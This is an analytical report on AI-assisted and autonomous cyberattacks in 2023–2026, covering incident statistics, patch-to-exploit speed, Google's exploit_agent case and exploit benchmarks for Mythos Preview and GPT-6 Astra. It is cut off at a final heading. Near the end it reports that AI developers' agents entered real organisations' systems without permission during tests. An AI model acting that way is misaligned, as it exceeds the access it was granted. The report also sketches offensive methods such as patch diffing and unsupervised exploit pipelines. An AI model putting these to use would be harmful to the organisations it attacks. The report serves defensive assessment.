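*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which, according to published reports, attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. AI ran 25 of the attacks on its own and part of each of another 67. In the remaining 197, it assisted a person.

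| Year | Incidents | Run wholly or partly by AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The 289 incidents include scams as well as break-ins. The earliest is a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and many of the others from 2023 and 2024 are deepfake frauds. A single report can also add several entries to the ledger, which has a separate one for each of the five state-linked chatbot users that Microsoft and OpenAI described in February 2024.

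Only 57 of the incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have a report from one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. The ledger lists 146 incidents as confirmed, but a statement from the AI company with evidence from its own systems is enough for that grade, even if no outsider has checked the claim.

Reporting bias could also explain some of the rise in the share run by AI. In early 2024, a government hacker using ChatGPT to translate documents was news. By 2026, hardly anyone would write a report about that, while an attack run by agents got international coverage. If reports of minor AI use became rarer, the share run by AI would rise even if attackers had changed nothing. The increase from 16% to 45% is large, and the detailed cases make it likely that much of it is real, but the ledger doesn't show how much comes from reporting bias.

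The ledger also misses attacks, probably very many, because investigators often can't tell whether AI was involved. Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 comes from servers that attackers left open, as with TrendAI's three cases, Fagerland's Cairn hackers and exploit_agent. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in the ledger, so the people who use agents may be more careful than it suggests.

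### Anthropic's risk scores

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports a similar shift among people who misused Anthropic's models. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second.

The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts for this too, but the study included only those with enough detail for investigators to match the users' actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The sample isn't representative of criminals, or even of Anthropic's banned users. It may favour riskier users, because someone who spends days inside a victim's network probably leaves more detail than someone who asks for one script. The study also ended before the release of ARTEX.

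Each account got a score out of 100:

- up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection
- up to 35 for how much the model and the product could help with the requested harm
- up to 30 for actual or potential impact.

Anthropic adds the score's three parts instead of multiplying them, so someone who builds working malware can score highly without a known victim. Guru and colleagues explain that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Scores could therefore rise without more attacks succeeding.

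A made-up example shows how selection could affect the trend. Suppose Anthropic studied 400 accounts in the first half of the year, and 134 of them, or 33.5%, were medium risk or higher. In the second half, the same mix of people misuse Claude, but investigators record enough detail to include only 105 of the 266 low-risk accounts, along with all 134 others. The share at medium risk or higher would rise to 134 out of 239, or 56%, without any change in behaviour. Investigators would have to leave out about 60% of the low-risk accounts for this to happen, so selection seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed.

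They also found that requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and those related to automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests related to developing tools fell by 12% and those related to phishing by 8.6%. These changes fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are modest. Over the whole year, 560 of the 832 users used Claude to help write malware, and only 54 used it to move through a victim's network.

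The users' skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score. Anthropic concludes that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without needing to become more skilled. But Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and experts can also write short, careless prompts.

### Have attacks really increased?

Asking the companies that clean up after break-ins how busy they are reduces the problem of what gets published. Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most reported dramatic increases. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) puts many of the rises between 30% and 100%, compared with a year earlier or the rest of 2026. The Israeli company Sygnia saw attacks triple and had to turn victims away.

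These firms have something to sell, and they counted all incidents, whether or not AI was involved. Rapid7's incidents rose by 41%, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous October, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. On this evidence, break-ins probably became more common, and the timing makes the new frameworks a plausible cause. It is less clear that the worst attacks also became more common.

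Some criminals were also struggling with the volume. One American company hacked by a ransomware gang agreed to pay, and the gang replied that it was too busy and would come back when it had capacity. More break-ins won't earn a gang like that much more money until it can also negotiate faster.

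## Is turning a patch into an attack within hours routine or new?

Many of the AI-assisted break-ins of 2026 succeeded because victims hadn't installed an available update. Attackers have long studied updates to find out what to attack. That method is routine, but a good model can now do in hours what used to take an expert weeks. Laboratory tests and at least one large attack support this, but statistics up to August 2026 don't clearly show that victims are worse off.

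### Why a fix gives away the flaw

Fixing a flaw means changing the code, and anyone can compare the new version with the old one, a technique known as *patch diffing*. Suppose an update makes a login page reject usernames of more than 64 characters. An attacker can guess that longer usernames did something harmful in the old version and start experimenting there. Patch diffing is harder with programs like Windows because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the attacker first has to reconstruct readable code from the program.

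A fix protects only the machines that install it and leaves the rest worse off, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Yet there are good reasons to install fixes slowly. Medical devices and factory equipment often have scheduled maintenance times, and large companies usually send an update to a few machines first. Under Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service, an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's devices, and the devices don't have to restart until day 11. Some machines never get a fix. Danfoss, a maker of refrigeration controllers, said most of the French supermarket systems that failed in cyberattacks in October 2026 were older models that no longer received updates, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

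Slow patching was tolerable because attackers were slow too. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, gives some examples. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw in remote-access equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Mandiant studied 25 n-days in 2020 and found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

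### What Google found on an open server

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on exploit_agent, the patch-comparing program from the exposed server. The program monitored popular web applications for updates. When one came out, it attacked sites still running the old version without waiting for human approval. It used several language models, some of which ran on the operator's own computers.

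The server also held data stolen from victims, scripts for guessing passwords, and scripts for planting webshells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder return to a web server. Another script removed webshells left by rival hackers. From the records, the operator appeared to be mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the files were in Russian. Help Net Security reports that one described the language model keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". The operator may still have been testing the program.

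Google called this the first time it had seen attackers fully automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee added that the automated process was used to gain access to organisations. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google hasn't said how many organisations were affected or shown that any exploit the program wrote led to the thefts. The operator could have stolen the data by guessing passwords. The public evidence supports only the more cautious account of Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, who describes a system that went from a published fix to an "attempted break-in".

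The program also worked on n-days, so it provides little evidence about whether attackers can automate the search for unknown flaws. Google gives a practical reason for attackers to prefer n-days. A model may have to search a whole codebase to find a zero-day, but for an n-day it mainly needs to read two versions of the code and the maker's notes on what changed.

### Four hours to the first PaperCut victim

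The August attack on PaperCut, the print-management program, is better evidence of harm. The security company GreyNoise traced it to an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a real victim's server in just under four hours. Once the wider campaign began, the attacker broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted 395 victim organisations in 48 countries and found that the attacker had collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of them.

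This campaign came four days after the flaws were disclosed. Security researchers using AI had built working attacks within a day, so writing the exploit probably took up only a small part of the four days. Most of that time may have passed before the attacker started work, and an automated system like exploit_agent would remove that delay too.

Together the two cases are suggestive, but the evidence in each is incomplete. The exploit_agent server shows an attack process that needs no approval, but its exploits have no confirmed victims. The PaperCut case has hundreds of victims, but the public accounts don't establish how much a person directed the agents.

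### How fast are the best models?

Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For Firefox, each model got the code change and both versions of the program, but no description of how to trigger the flaw. The Windows test was harder because the models had to work from reconstructed code, though they also got Microsoft's short public notes.

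The researchers first tested whether a model could crash the old version but not the patched one, which would show that it had found the flaw the patch fixed. They then tested whether it could turn the crash into a working exploit. Each model had three attempts per flaw at each step. The table compares Mythos Preview, which is restricted, with Opus 4.8, which is publicly available.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
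|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, out of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 8 | 2 |
| Windows flaws triggered, out of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced the first of its eight Firefox exploits in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Opus 4.5, an older model, could trigger only two of the Firefox flaws, so models have improved quickly.

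These exploits fell short of real attacks. The researchers tested Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, not the full browser, and the Windows flaws only help someone who can already run programs on the machine. The researchers had also switched off the models' safeguards. The test does show that the models can do the reverse engineering, which used to be the scarcest skill. It doesn't show that a lone operator could now build such exploits with "no specialized expertise", as the researchers conclude, because experts had chosen the flaws and built the software around the model.

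The Firefox test also showed that users can be exposed even if they update promptly. Mozilla publishes the source code for Firefox, its browser, so a fix can become visible before the new version is ready. For these flaws, the median gap was 19 days. There was a similar gap for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites. An early copy of the fixed code was public before the official fix came out on 21 October 2026, so attackers could compare it with the old version before most users had anything to install.

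### How long do attackers take?

Mandiant and Google have measured the average time between a flaw's fix and its first known exploitation. The earlier figures below come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Average time to exploitation |
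|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

A negative number means that attackers, on average, struck before the fix came out. The average can be negative only because it includes zero-days, so it is a poor measure of how quickly attackers turn patches into exploits. Suppose attackers exploit each zero-day 20 days before its fix and each n-day 40 days after. If half the flaws are zero-days, the average is 10 days. If 70% are zero-days, it falls to −2 days, even though attackers still take 40 days to exploit each n-day.

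In 2023, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws, or 70%, were zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives this high share as one reason for the fall to five days, along with faster exploitation of n-days. The exploitation dates are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* notes that victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter.

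AI can't explain most of the fall, because the average had already dropped from 63 days to five by 2023, when attackers were only starting to use chatbots. Mandiant's Jurgen Kutscher says that even in 2025, breaches were not "the direct result of AI". In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), he attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and system failures.

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's figure is much longer than Google's partly because a median is less sensitive to a few very early attacks and VulnCheck's list includes many older and more obscure flaws.

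But VulnCheck found no surge in early attacks. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. This is the best evidence against a general speed-up, though the data end in June, before the release of ARTEX and the PaperCut attack.

### More flaws, and more attacks on them

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a September 2026 Google analysis by Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee, found that monthly disclosures of new flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. It concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The next table uses monthly averages from that analysis, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The n-day row is the number of exploited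 flaws minus the number of zero-days, which assumes that every exploited flaw was one or the other.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

N-days nearly tripled, while zero-days rose by a little over a third. Much of the rise in zero-days comes from August, which had 22. The average for the previous seven months must have been about nine or ten, only slightly above the 2025 rate. August could be the start of a trend or just a bad month. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's warning that counts this small can jump when a big software maker publishes a batch of fixes or attackers run a large campaign.

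The rise in exploited n-days is consistent with AI helping attackers turn patches into attacks, but Google calls this only a possibility. There are at least three other explanations.

One explanation is that researchers are looking harder for flaws, often with AI of their own, so attackers have more fixes to study. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so they already had more than they used. But few of those flaws may have been useful to them, and disclosures of flaws that Google rates high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

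Another explanation is better reporting. Companies that protect WordPress websites began registering many more flaws in 2024, and Garrity links this to the rise in known exploited flaws that year. In the first half of 2026, 79 different sources were each the first to report the exploitation of at least one flaw. As more companies watch for attacks, the count of known exploited flaws will rise even if the number of attacks doesn't.

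The increase may also continue an older trend. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. AI may have contributed to that rise too, but the frameworks that let agents run whole attacks were not yet widely available.

AI-written exploits that don't work also make the threat harder to measure. Hundreds appeared online in the days after the PHP fixes, and security teams had to spend time checking them. Anyone who measured the threat by counting published exploits would have badly overestimated it. Google's figures should be much less affected, because they count flaws that attackers have exploited in practice. The useless exploits also show why it matters that Xiao and colleagues' results come from strong models with a reliable way to check their work.

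### Who is hurt when days become hours?

Google's John Hultquist, quoted in Hindustan Times, sees attackers mostly going after known vulnerabilities. This supports the view that AI is speeding up ordinary crime, both in the methods attackers use and in the targets they choose. Installing the patch still works, and a company a year behind on updates was already vulnerable before attacks got faster.

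The change from days to hours may not matter much for companies that patch slowly. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch used to be 32 days and has since grown. As a rough model, suppose half of the vulnerable systems are still unpatched after 32 days, a quarter after 64, and so on. Most of them would then still be unpatched whether an attack came within hours or within a few days.

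| Attack begins | Systems still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 30 days after the fix | 52% |
| 4 days after the fix | 92% |
| 6 hours after the fix | Over 99% |

An attacker who turns a patch into an attack in four days instead of 30 has about 76% more systems to attack. Doing it in six hours instead of four days adds only another 8%. On these numbers, attackers gained most of the advantage from speed when they went from weeks to days.

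A company that installs every fix within two days is safe from an attack that starts on day four, but not from one that starts after six hours. So the latest gains in speed mostly threaten organisations that follow good practice, including some hardened targets. This is the best argument that turning patches into attacks within hours is more than faster ordinary crime, because a defence that depended on attackers being slow could fail even though their methods are old.

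Official advice is already changing. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, asks organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. America's CISA recommends as little as three days for the most dangerous cases. An attacker with a working exploit after four hours could act before either deadline, but would still have to find the organisation and get past its other defences.

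AI that supplies expertise could also change which flaws attackers target. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and companies can use such ratings to decide what to fix first. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely targets, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely. If attackers could do this routinely, they would probably exploit a growing share of all flaws. Instead, VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, though attackers may exploit some of the recent flaws later.

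### What would show that victims are worse off?

Counts of exploited flaws can't settle this question because they don't measure how many people each flaw harms. The two PaperCut flaws, for example, add only two to the count, although one campaign using them hit 395 organisations.

The most useful evidence would be three dates for each break-in: when the fix became available, when the victim installed it (if ever), and when the attacker got in. If AI is changing outcomes, a growing share of victims should be organisations that were only hours or days behind on patching, or that patched within the recommended time but after the attacker got in. If nearly all victims are still months behind, faster exploits are probably making little difference to who gets hacked.

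Investigators should also report times for n-days and zero-days separately, and include the spread as well as the average. It would help to know whether attackers had started exploiting flaws that experts considered unlikely targets. Google could also match exploit_agent's logs to a victim's server records to show that one of the program's exploits let the attacker in.

Even then, faster exploitation might only replace other ways of breaking in. A gang that would have bought a stolen password might exploit a newly patched flaw instead, and the victim would lose the same data. To show extra harm, researchers would need to find more successful break-ins or larger losses overall, ideally by comparing similar organisations that patch at different speeds. If the time attackers needed to write exploits by hand used to protect organisations that patched quickly, those organisations' advantage over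 slower ones should shrink as attackers automate the work.

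## Can AI models find and exploit flaws that human experts could not?

The best AI models can find and exploit some flaws faster and more cheaply than human experts, and can search more code than most security teams could afford to. No published result clearly shows a model doing something that the best experts couldn't have done with enough time. But attackers can do just as much damage with a flaw that experts could have found but didn't.

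### Three meanings of "beyond human"

People who call a model's hacking ability superhuman may mean any of three things:

- *Cheaper or faster*: the model does what an expert could do, for less money or in less time.
- *Broader*: the model covers more code, or more specialisms, than any team could.
- *Beyond any expert*: the model finds or exploits a flaw that the best people would miss however long they looked.

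A model that is only cheaper or faster than human experts is consistent with the acceleration view. The clearest support for the novel-capability view would be a model that can find or exploit flaws that no expert could, but it is very hard to prove that such a model exists. A flaw may have stayed in a program for 20 years because nobody with the right skills studied that code, or because a spy agency found it and kept quiet. Showing the flaw to experts doesn't settle the question either, because they might understand it but never have found it themselves.

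Human experts could often match the breadth of an AI model's search if someone paid for their time. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. At one working day per entry point, the job would take one human expert about 30 years, or a team of 30 about a year. Google could hire such a team, but a ransomware gang or the volunteers who maintain a small project couldn't.

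### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview could exploit the zero-days it had found in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected partners.

The researchers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, started Claude Code with Mythos Preview, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then searched one file each, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. Another copy then checked the reports and discarded trivial ones.

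The table shows the four flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe in most detail.

| Software | Age of flaw | What the flaw allows | Did the model exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crashing a machine remotely | It could crash the machine |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Full control of some servers, without a password | Yes |
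| FFmpeg, which many services use to handle video | 16 years | Crashing the program | It could crash the program, and the researchers doubt that much more is possible |
| An unnamed program that separates customers' systems in a cloud service | Not given | Writing to memory outside the customer's own system | No working exploit beyond a possible crash |

The OpenBSD flaw is an example of what the model had to find. When data goes missing between two computers, the receiving computer reports which parts arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported part was valid, but not the start. The missing check is normally harmless, but computers store these positions as numbers that eventually wrap round to zero, like a car's mileage counter, so a start far enough outside the valid range can count as both too low and too high. The program then reaches a state that should be impossible, and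 the machine crashes.

Seeing how the two mistakes combine takes careful reasoning, but an expert could follow the whole explanation. The FreeBSD flaw was simpler, and the defences that would normally stop such an attack happened not to apply in that part of the code. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a model can search files that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them. This is good evidence that models can search more widely than people, but not that they have an ability no expert has.

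The model found a flaw in FFmpeg that fuzzers had missed after trying millions of random video files. The flaw appears only if a single frame is divided into 65,536 pieces, while real video uses a handful, so random testing would presumably almost never trigger it. Human reviewers missed it too, but we don't know how many had looked closely at the flawed code.

### How much of this did people confirm?

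Carlini and colleagues claim to have found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws with an AI model. When they published, professional reviewers had checked 198 reports. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of these and were within one level in 98%.

The figure of thousands is therefore partly a projection. Anthropic sends the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 they reviewed may not be typical of the rest. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reasonably kept the details of the others secret, so outsiders could check very few.

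Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints for some of the secret findings. Each fingerprint is a short code calculated from the full report. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic already had that exact document in April. The fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

A better reason to believe that most of the findings are genuine is that the researchers concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, which a standard tool detects very reliably when the program runs. Anthropic had earlier used the same kind of check on Firefox flaws found by the older model Claude Opus 4.6. It sent 112 of them to Mozilla, and all were real. Mythos Preview also reported many logic flaws, like the one in the two-factor login that criminals planned to exploit. These need more human review because no such check exists for them.

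### What did a finding cost, and who helped?

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average finding cost at most $500. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

At an assumed rate of $2,000 a day, $20,000 would pay for ten days of a specialist's work. One specialist seems very unlikely to find several dozen flaws in OpenBSD in that time. This comparison leaves out the cost of checking the findings, which could be the larger expense for an organisation that receives thousands of them.

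Carlini and colleagues say that the model found almost all the flaws without human help after the first request, although people chose the programs, wrote the software that organised the search, and reviewed the results. In browsers, the model found flaws and built the first stage of an attack alone, but the researchers then worked with it to make some attacks more serious. One of the most alarming results, a web page that could give an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system, came from this joint work.

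Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked the model to find and exploit flaws overnight, and had a working exploit by morning. This suggests a user needs little security skill to get one. But they worked at the company that built the model and could use it without the restrictions outsiders face.

### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Opus 4.6 found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

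The researchers also use a five-level scale to grade the worst crash a model can cause at each of those 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this worried them more than the model's ability to find flaws, because the model could combine small footholds into a complete attack.

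In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four Linux flaws into an attack that gave full control of the machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it. The model also found several flaws that an outsider could trigger, but after several thousand scans it still couldn't exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence.

The same researchers warn that some defences work by making an attack tedious rather than impossible. If an attack takes an expert three weeks of trial and error, most experts will never try it on an ordinary target, even though they have the skill. If a model can do the same work overnight, attacks that were never worth anyone's time could become common. Here a gain in speed has much the same effect as a new capability, so it is hard to assign every result to one view or the other.

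Among the April results, two exploits for older Linux flaws come closest to being beyond human experts. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts succeeded. The researchers then spent several days checking and writing up two of the exploits, and said they would be surprised if they had got everything right. They knew the exploits worked, because running them gave full control of the machine, but they were less sure exactly how. They also noted that they weren't Linux kernel developers, and that a specialist might have had much less trouble.

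### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, disputes that finding these flaws required Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argues that small, cheap models recover much of the same analysis when given the relevant code. All eight models that AISLE tested detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw. Fort concludes that the lasting advantage lies in a system with security expertise built in, rather than in the model. AISLE runs such a system, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

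According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, a second company, Vidoc Security, tried to reproduce the findings using GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent. Neither company disputed that Mythos Preview was a strong model overall.

The obvious reply is that AISLE had already done the searching. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, stresses that AISLE never showed a cheap model finding these flaws when simply pointed at a large codebase. AISLE's researchers also accepted that working exploits might need a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

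*Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning company Semgrep, tested whether models could find the FreeBSD flaw when given the whole file that contained it. Each model had eight attempts. Opus 4.6 identified the right function (a named block of code) seven times, but only after first naming a wrong one. GPT-5.4 identified it twice, and the best open model, Qwen 3.6-plus, once. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini all recognised the flaw.

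Anthropic's agents also searched one file at a time, so Semgrep's whole-file test is fairly close to what each copy of Mythos Preview had to do. Opus 4.6 did quite well on that test, so Mythos Preview may have been only modestly better at finding this flaw. Its advantage in exploiting the flaw was clearer, because Opus 4.6 had needed human guidance to do so and Mythos Preview hadn't.

False alarms are the main difficulty with using small models for the search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is dangerous. A small model that always recognises the dangerous one, but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, would produce about 500 false alarms for one real flaw. A score of eight out of eight on the code containing the flaw measures how often models recognise it, not how often they raise false alarms. But a well-designed system can test each suspicion by running the program, as Anthropic's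 did, and discard those it can't confirm. Fort is right that much of the value lies in that system, at least for flaws that a computer can check.

AISLE's record supports him too. According to The Decoder, the company says it has found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and five in curl, a widely used download tool. In a later post, AISLE says that it and Anthropic each found three published FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle. That count leaves out any flaws the companies can't yet disclose, and it doesn't compare how hard the flaws were to exploit.

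If a very small model can recognise a flaw when given the right 50 lines, an expert reading those lines carefully could probably do so too. The hard part was knowing where to look. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* was more surprised that human researchers had missed these flaws than that AI had found them. This supports the view that Mythos's advantage was in searching more code, rather than in finding flaws that no expert could. But the critics could only test flaws that Anthropic had published, and Anthropic says the exploits it could discuss were the simplest ones.

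### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Tests by outside groups give a better idea of whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the *capture-the-flag* challenge, in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

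The harder test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

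In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed in its first test |

AISI initially reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by a gap as large as 6 successes to 3 nearly one time in five by chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

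Both ranges were easier than a real company's network in several ways:

- The model started with access to the network, so it could skip the break-in.
- No defenders were watching or responding.
- The network lacked the defensive software that companies often use.
- The model lost nothing by doing things that would set off alarms.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, and that the test can't show how it would do against well-defended ones. The test also can't show abilities beyond those of human experts, because such experts built the ranges and arranged the flaws into a path they knew would work. A perfect score would show that a model can follow a route people had already worked out, perhaps much more cheaply than they could.

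### How fast are models improving?

AISI also measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute time horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed substantially above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

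These estimates have several weaknesses. Human experts were timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't show where it would start to fail. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, compared with 100 million on the ranges, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do. However, the pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and AISI gets a similar 4.2 months from the software tasks of METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities.

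A model that completes a 12-hour task has done something an expert could do in 12 hours, so a longer time horizon isn't evidence that models have passed the best experts. The growth in time horizons is better evidence of how quickly expert labour is becoming cheap, especially as other developers catch up. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in AISI's cyber tests. AISI later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that this couldn't be used to predict how soon downloadable models would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

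### GPT-6 Astra and the newest results

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was another large improvement. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to evaluate it on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. The scores compare only the two models, so they don't show whether human experts could have solved the same 86 challenges, or how many of the other 140 they could have solved.

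Some older tests may also overstate the models' ability, because their training data may include descriptions of well-known flaws. Anthropic's researchers tested Mythos Preview on undiscovered flaws partly for this reason. An article on an Italian website, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, draws on OpenAI's launch figures and reports that the model's score on one benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorization may explain some of the drop, but the new problems may also be harder.

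AISI's Zero Energy range comes closer to testing for an ability beyond that of experts. Both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra beat it without a planned route. To show that experts couldn't have done the same, someone would have to give a strong human team the same network and plenty of time. Even if the team succeeded, the team would probably cost far more than the models did.

AI developers' own agents also entered real organisations' systems without permission during tests in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) describes one such case at OpenAI.

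### What Microsoft sees attackers doing

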